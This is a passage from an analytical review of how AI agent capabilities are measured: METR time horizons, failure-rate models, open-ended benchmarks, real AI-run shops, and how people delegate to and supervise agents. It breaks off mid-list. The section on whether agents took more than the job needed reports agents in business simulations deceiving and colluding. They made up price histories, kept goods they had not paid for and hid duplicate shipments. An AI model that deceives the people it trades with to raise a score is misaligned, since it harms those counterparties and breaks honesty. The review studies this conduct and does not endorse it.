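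METR needed longer tasks because those in its original time-horizon calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results from an updated task suite on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), drawing on the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the METR time horizon would grow tenfold each year.

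The new suite includes much longer tasks than the old one, as well as some that call for judgment, on which agents did worse. Most of the times given for humans to complete the tasks are estimates rather than measurements, so the figure of "about a working week" depends heavily on how well METR's staff and advisers can guess how long the tasks take.

### How far the numbers depend on the human times

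Even in Time Horizon 1.1, 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates rather than measured times. Where METR did time people, it excluded failed attempts and treated the average of the successful ones as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. This widened the confidence intervals for individual models by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%, because hours of work without finishing are evidence that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest.

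A systematic error in METR's human times could matter more. If the times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, METR's time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. For an estimate of 12 hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

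The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor cancels out. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every agent's measured task length is too low by a factor of 2.3, but the time between doublings stays the same. With a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size shifts the date at which agents reach a given task length by about five months.

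Errors in measuring task length distort the growth rate if they differ between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than they look, and growth has been faster than the published rate. Kwa and colleagues found a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs for which annotators estimated how long a person would take. The doubling time on those tasks was about 70 days. The annotators had underestimated how long the easiest repairs would take METR's contractors, which probably lowered the figures for weaker models and made the trend too steep.

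A doubling time also applies only to the kind of work in the suite. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Within the original suite, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as limited resources and a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

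### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's curve assumes that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. All the systems shared one spline. They repeatedly fitted both methods to part of the data and tested the predictions on the rest, and the spline predicted success better than the straight line.

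They found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For an agent in the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in ability is enough to raise its METR time horizon a lot.

This makes the growth since 2023 a little less impressive. GPT-4's estimate at the start of that period was 3.5 minutes, so part of the later rise was within the range where extra length adds little difficulty. But the leading agents passed that range long ago, and their estimates kept rising. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice that for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, although both intervals are wide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential. They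 also found that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to its difficulty for AI systems, which is the assumption the measure most depends on.

The exact shape of the trend is less certain. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fit the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* presents four trend models that fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well. The choice between them matters mainly for projections, which differ widely.

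### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's curve shows how often agents succeed at tasks of each length, but not why they fail more often at longer ones. In 2025 Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation, that an agent runs the same risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then have a half-life. An agent that completes half of two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks.

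Ord observed that this model fitted the original data well. It is close to the logistic curve for short tasks, but for long ones the two are very far apart. For the agent in the earlier example, they give these chances of success:

| Task length | Logistic curve (h = 2 hours, β = 1) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 80 hours | 2.4% | About one in a trillion |

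Later analyses found that the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on, and in 2026 Ord concluded that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. With a falling rate, agents would complete long tasks more often than a constant rate implies, because an agent that had not failed in the first few hours would be less likely to fail in the next one.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve cannot show that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, because the curve mixes tasks that differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and the agent fails at a constant rate within each task. Its chance of success halves with every hour of task length on the hard tasks and every eight hours on the easy ones. The overall success rate falls from 100% to 71% over the first hour of task length, but only from 25% to 23% between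 eight and nine hours, because at those lengths nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to drop from 29% an hour to 9%, even though it is constant within each task.

Zhao proves that the problem is general. If an agent's 80% METR time horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as was roughly true of the models in the original study, either a constant or a rising failure rate within each task could have produced exactly the same curve. Adding more tasks would not help distinguish between the two if METR ran each task only once.

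If repeated runs show that an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others of the same length, the tasks must differ in how hard they are for that agent. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs agreed in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. An anonymous study that Zhao cites used repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks and found that failure rates rise as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion.

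These differences between tasks also affect METR's 80% time horizon, because a curve for tasks of typical difficulty reaches 80% success at a different length from a curve that averages over easy and hard tasks. According to the work on METR's trajectories that found four equally good trends, the published 80% figures are off by about a factor of ten.

Even with repeated runs, measuring how the failure rate changes within a task requires assuming that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains of 24 steps eight times each, and did the same with 48-step versions that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573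 of 800 when another 24 followed.

Zhao found a drop in all four experiments, one of which used a different model. On Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Small models doing arithmetic are a poor guide to how much this matters when leading agents write software. But the result is a reason to doubt both the correction and Ord's reading, because a failure rate that seems to rise during long tasks could come from early steps being harder in longer tasks.

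Records of failed runs give more direct evidence. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2. o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. An agent that notices a mistake and recovers does not have to get through every minute without error, so its chance of completing an 80-hour task is probably far higher than the one in a trillion implied by a constant failure rate.

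## How agents do on work with no fixed end point

METR time horizons have grown quickly, but they cover only bounded tasks designed to be self-contained and well specified. An agent that progresses from two-hour tasks of this kind to week-long ones has become better at reaching end points that other people set. It might do much worse if it had to choose the end point itself, or if there were none.

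Agents do well on some open-ended work with a clear score, and they have the most trouble with work that is hard to check. The evidence is easy to misread because a task can lack an end point and still be easy to check. Making a program run faster is open-ended, for example, but timing two versions immediately shows which is better. Marking a philosophy essay ends once the examiner gives a mark, but the mark is hard to check because another examiner may disagree with it.

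### What the measured tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones: a computer scores every task, other agents are rarely involved, resources are seldom scarce, one mistake seldom ruins the work, and little changes unless the agent changes it. A shop manager, by contrast, has competitors, a limited budget and suppliers who raise their prices. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites the list as a reason not to read too much into the results.

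In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) put the average messiness of the original suite's tasks at about 3.7 on Kwa and colleagues' 16-point scale. None of the tasks scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Kwa and colleagues' finding that agents improved about as fast on messier tasks is therefore based on comparing tidy tasks with somewhat less tidy ones.

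Measured success also depends on how the work is scored. METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. When METR's staff reviewed the work as a whole, they found none of it ready to use, because of problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. They estimated that even the code that passed needed about 26 more minutes of human work on average. The percentages are out of date because the model is from early 2025, but they show how much an automatic score can leave out.

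A similar gap appears in work that employees assign. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its staff than on METR's original suite. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. On METR's curve, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and a β of 1 would complete 93% of three-hour tasks. The gap may arise because staff describe tasks less carefully than METR does or assign harder ones, but people disagree about how to interpret it.

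### Why training favours work that can be checked

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. This takes a great many scores, so scoring has to be quick and inexpensive. It also has to be hard to game, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

Mathematics and programming suit the method because a computer can check an answer or run a test. If a test takes ten seconds, one computer can check 10,000 attempts in about 28 hours. An attempt at running a real shop for a year yields one number that depends partly on luck, and 10,000 attempts would take 10,000 shop-years. The choice of a research direction is even harder to judge, because it may take years to see whether it was good, and people may still disagree.

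Progress has followed this pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, but it had only about a year of data on older models for that test. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says that agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, as in finding security holes or rewriting existing programs. The agents were much weaker at work that required strategic judgment or a good understanding of an adversary.

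This explains a gap between kinds of work, but agents will not necessarily remain poor at open-ended tasks. A developer can make some of these tasks checkable by adding a number to maximise and a simulator that runs faster than real time. For example, the number could be profit over a year of trading, which a computer can simulate in far less than a year.

### METR's tests of judgment

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This weakness matters because a task is open-ended when the agent has to decide what counts as doing well. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects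 lasting several weeks.

METR added more such tests over the following months. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 with Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report, and with Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of conceptual arguments with ratings (METR, 2026). It used the argumentation test again to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

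According to the same article, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Either clearing the bar does not require being useful to METR, or the two statements cover different sets of designs. The models have improved in both cases, but a few judgments from one organisation's staff are not enough to measure how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

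Both tasks end once the agent has produced a test design or a score for an argument. The results are therefore evidence about judgment, which an agent with a standing objective would need, but they are little evidence about whether it could keep working toward that objective for months. METR's view of the strongest models in November was similar to its view in June. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

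### Choosing experiments

TasteVal suggests the opposite. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, such as training a language model or selecting the data for one. The tasks are open-ended because the best possible score is far above what an expert reaches, so a better result is nearly always possible. However, each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip and 120 hours of elapsed time.

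The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so that a model cannot do well just by being a good programmer. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and models are compared with the best human attempt.

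The main measure compares how much computing the model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing and the model needs 10, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

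The compute multiplier does not measure how far an agent can get, which also matters on an open-ended task. Once a model beats the expert's final score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score, so any further improvement does not raise the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn's other measure compares final scores, regardless of how much compute the model used. It has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. Models have therefore become much faster at reaching an expert's result, while their final results have improved at a steadier pace. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because each further gain in score may be harder than the last.

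Newer models make better use of a long run. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its result after the first 30 hours of computing in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models often stuck with their first working solution and adjusted its settings.

To find out how much the models relied on a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the models were at a disadvantage because the experts they were compared with could see their own scores. Both models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.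 Opus 5.0 was thus better at working out what to aim for, a skill METR had found weak in Mythos 5.

The models also had weaknesses that are harder to see on a short, clearly scored task. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. None of the 540 final submissions from models contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any human submission, so this reflects what the tasks called for more than a gap between models and people.

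Jaffe and Sherburn gave the agents the research problem, and choosing a problem may be harder than working on an assigned one. In *rTaste* (2026), agents start from a published paper and decide what to test. *rTaste* also cites findings that agents are overconfident about their success on coding tasks with clear criteria. An overconfident agent may stop too early when nobody has said what counts as finished.

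### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid work that people have to judge. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects from freelance professionals, in fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took the professionals about 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

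The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so agents still fall short on more than half the projects. Rapid progress is not limited to tasks with automatic scores, since a computer cannot easily check whether an animation would satisfy a client.

Each project in the Remote Labor Index has a set deliverable, such as a floor plan or a video, and the agent is done when it hands over the files. Real freelance work often has a less clear end, because clients ask for changes and may come back with another job. The index therefore shows that agents can do much more valuable work of the kind people buy, but not that this work is becoming open-ended.

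### A simulated year of business

Vending-Bench comes closer to a standing objective. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, released it in early 2025. In the current version, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and one simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Demand varies with the weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds.

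The agent's instructions are to maximise its profits and bank balance over one year. Only the final balance counts, not unrealised profits. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The task is open-ended because a higher balance is always better, but it is not a standing objective, since nothing after day 365 counts.

The deadline limits how much the agent should invest. Suppose it could spend ten days without sales to find better suppliers, and then earn 10% more per day. This pays only if more than 110 days remain when the search starts, by the formula for a task with a deadline. In the last week even ordinary restocking can lose money, because drinks left unsold at the deadline are worth nothing to the agent. A shopkeeper who planned to stay in business would make both investments more readily.

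In the original version, every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Wang and colleagues note that agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, found that it was still being charged the daily fee and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The decisions in these runs were simple, so being able to make each one correctly might not be enough to run the business for a year.

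Uncorrected small errors do more damage in longer runs. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of other multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions with definite answers. The original error typically came 18% of the way through the run, and in 72% of runs the agents' own records contained evidence against it before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. An agent with a standing objective would have more time both to notice a mistake and to build on it.

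The leading models now get through the simulated year. Andon Labs reports that runs last 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout, with no sign of getting worse. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting balance. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published in September 2026, the company reported averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Claude Opus 5 had made $11,182. Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal, so skill at designing experiments does not reliably carry over to running a business.

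Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record balances, which rise by about $822 for each month later a model is released. This linear trend is not directly comparable to the exponential growth in METR time horizons, because a single machine can sell only a limited number of drinks and profit does not measure task difficulty.

### Real shops

Project Vend tested an agent with real customers, who try things that simulated ones do not. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They included no end date, so this was a standing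 objective, though the experimenters could stop the agent at any time.

The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that would have cost it $15. It also invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person.

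In a later phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking stock and costs. Claudius had to follow a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, and another agent acted as its manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to the procedures, so the newer models don't fully explain it. The agents were still too accommodating. Claudius was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that American law forbids trading onion futures.

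Other businesses have had mixed results. Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The same article describes a San Francisco shop run by Andon Labs' technology. In September 2026 it had few useful goods, no customers and mounting losses. In Stockholm, Andon Labs leased a café and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong trade after two weeks, too short a time to tell whether the café will last.

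Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, also leaves the choice of business to the agent. Models start real companies based on their own ideas, and Andon Labs ranks the models by profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and the ability to create further agents. People could not help them, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages.

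All 15 businesses lost money. The five run by Fable 5.2 made 11 sales in total and lost an average of $203 each. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent the least. Most new businesses lose money in their first 77 hours, so these results are very weak evidence of whether the agents could have made a profit over a year.

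| Test | Period that counts | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | One simulated year | Final bank balance | $15,515 from $500 for the best model |
| Project Vend, first phase | No end date; ran about a month | Profit | Lost more than $200 |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | 77 hours | Profit | All 15 businesses lost money |

### Whether agents took more than the job needed

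Agents in these tests have treated other parties badly to make money. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and may trade or cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes TechCrunch's summary that Claude Opus 5 had "lied and colluded" its way to the top of Andon Labs' simulation in July. The three models Andon Labs tested in September did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

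The agents behaved harmfully in pursuit of an open-ended objective, but this was different from the power-seeking in the theorems. They gained money and stock that they could use or sell within the year, which they had been instructed to maximise. None of these accounts describes an agent trying to prevent its own shutdown, get access to other computers or gain authority it did not need for the business.

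That absence is weak evidence, because a simulation with one vending machine offers few ways to gain power. An agent cannot open a second site or lend money to a rival unless the simulation allows it. Make Me a Million-Bench allows far more. An agent there has a bank account and can create other agents, so it could expand, but 77 hours is little time for expansion to become profitable.

The year-long deadline may even have encouraged the deception, because a supplier who discovers the lie after day 365 can't affect the agent's score. A business that planned to trade for decades would have a reputation to protect. An agent with a longer objective horizon has more reason to gather resources, but it can also have more reason to keep its promises, as long as it still depends on the people it deals with.

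In the real shops, the agents often lost control to people instead. Customers talked Claudius into discounts and persuaded the agent running the Wall Street Journal's machine to give away its stock. Andon Labs gave Mona authority over the café, signing the lease and handing over the budget before the agent had sold any coffee.

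## What people hand over to agents in practice

Andon Labs gave Mona a whole café as an experiment, but people who use agents in their own work usually hand over much less. The best evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which analyse records of how people use their agents, so it mostly concerns software and AI research. People are assigning longer tasks, and agents are running for more hours in total. There is much less evidence that people are assigning tasks with no end, partly because the companies' studies do not count such tasks.

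### The length of assigned tasks

*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how long a person would have taken to do what users asked of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. A language model made the estimates from records of Codex sessions. In May 2026, 80.6% of the individual users in the sample made at least one request estimated at more than 30 minutes of human work, 70.2% made one estimated at more than an hour, and 25.6% made one estimated at more than eight hours. The share above eight hours had grown fastest since December, from a low base.

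These figures are shares of people, not of requests, so although many people have tried handing over a day's work, most requests could still be short. If only three requests in a thousand are eight hours long, someone who makes 100 requests in a month still has a 26% chance of making at least one that long. The figures also count requests whether or not Codex succeeded, and OpenAI calls them directional because a model made the estimates.

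OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found, based on internal data and staff impressions, that the company's own researchers were also delegating "higher level and longer-horizon tasks" more often. The study grouped tasks by how long a person would need for them, so "longer-horizon" here means greater task length. It did not address the objective horizon.

### How often agents finish what they are given

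OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave to coding agents. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length. But in the last six months of the data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Each intervention in effect splits a task into shorter ones, so these successes are weaker evidence of long delegation than the task lengths suggest.

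The study left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably skews the sample towards bounded work, because it is easier to tell whether an agent fixed a bug than whether it picked a promising line of research.

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* study (2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

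Agents' success varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. Monitoring, like the earlier example of watching a website, is a long task made up of small jobs.

This spread means that the overall rate can change even if the agents don't. If a team divides its agents' tasks evenly between monitoring and inference code, the agents complete 52% of them at the rates above. If monitoring grows to 80% of the tasks, they complete 68%. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

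An agent's success rate may also stay flat as the agent improves if researchers respond by giving it harder tasks. Grouping tasks by length solves only part of this problem, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Why workplace results fall below the benchmarks

A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks looks low compared with a METR time horizon of about a working week. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts of benchmark results are badly misleading about what agents can do at work and how fast they are improving.

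Naam uses ECI, an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, to estimate the length of METR tasks that the model would complete 80% of the time. Naam then compares this estimate with the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. When the models match, the estimate is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Task lengths in the original *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, are 111 and 114 times the two companies' figures.

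For the most capable models as of September 1, Naam gives a benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's workplace figure and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace figures of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. These ratios are about four times those for matching models, so much of the larger gap seems to come from comparing the best available model with the models staff actually used.

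OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on Naam's figure. Two success rates are enough to fix METR's curve. If every task is placed in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, at about 2 hours 50 minutes or 5 hours 40 minutes, the curve gives these results:

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
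| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result at 80% success is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It is only slightly higher than the March result, which fits Naam's claim that the workplace figure has grown far more slowly than the benchmark projections. At 50% success, however, the length rose 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is not far from the 3.6 months reported for METR's new suite.

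The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. At 50%, a 40-hour working week is about 18 times the October figure, compared with Naam's ratio of 133. The 80% lengths are also less trustworthy because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. The mix of tasks changed too, so better agents may not account for all of the growth, even at 50%.

Naam lists three replies to the argument: ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some tasks people assign are impossible.

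Using METR's own results instead of ECI does not remove the gap. In METR's original study, models' 80% time horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50% horizons. If the same is true of GPT-6 Astra and its 50% horizon is 40 hours, then its 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours, at least 33 times Naam's 12 minutes.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic is far ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the company's historical rate, but that estimate measures progress on benchmarks, not success on assigned work. Even if Anthropic is far ahead, its lead could not explain why OpenAI's models do worse at OpenAI than their benchmark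 scores predict.

Impossible tasks are a better explanation, at least for the gap at 80%. An employee, unlike METR, may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it has no access to. If 15% of assigned tasks are impossible whatever their length, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If β is 1, this alone cuts its 80% length to a quarter. With just under 20% of tasks impossible, the 80% length would be 33 times shorter than if every task were possible. But the 50% length would fall by only about 40%, so impossible tasks cannot explain the 18-fold gap there.

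METR's human times may explain more of that gap, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would need, October's 2 hours 13 minutes corresponds to 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, which would close most or all of the gap. But the ratio comes from a small set of repairs, and OpenAI's estimates are for "a human", who might or might not know the code.

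Naam's comparison is therefore weak evidence that METR has the growth rate wrong, but better evidence that people can't hand an agent a week of their own work and leave just because its METR time horizon is a week. A researcher whose agent completes about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help has good reason to check on it or to give it a smaller piece of the work.

### How long agents run, and how closely people watch

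At OpenAI, the total time agents spend running has grown faster than the length of their tasks. Before June 2026, its research agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI reports that the November study found an average of 5.7 workdays of agent time per researcher per day in October, after an elevenfold increase.

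Much of this time comes from running several agents at once. More than two thirds of the researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running simultaneously. An average of 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours, which five agents can reach if each runs for a little over nine hours. By June, the busiest 1% of daily Codex users across OpenAI regularly used more than 60 agent-hours a day. That total could come from a few long assignments or hundreds of short ones.

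Better data on single stretches of work come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) timed each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January.

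The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or tried more ambitious projects with it. The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that newcomers may have contributed to the decline, since the number of users doubled in about a month, and that people may have returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

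Anthropic concludes that people give agents less latitude than the agents could handle. It contrasts the 99.9th-percentile turn, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The conclusion may be right, but this contrast can't establish it, because an agent might take 42 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours. In that case, the user would already have given the agent as much as it could handle.

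How people supervise the agent is more informative. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for less experienced users. As people gain experience, they seem to move from checking every step to watching for problems.

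Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. A project may therefore last for days without the agent deciding its direction for more than an hour at a time.

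Anthropic's own staff intervened less often between August and December 2025, with the average falling from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. At the company's present scale, people could not review most actions. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked actions before the agents took them and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed about 50 of them.

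Later data from Anthropic cover about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. By then, users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure shows how much people rely on Claude Code, but it includes time they spent directing the agent. The sample also averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it can't be used to track projects over months.

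### Who decides what to work on

The September study at OpenAI comes closest to measuring how much of the direction of research people hand over. It used a classification from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
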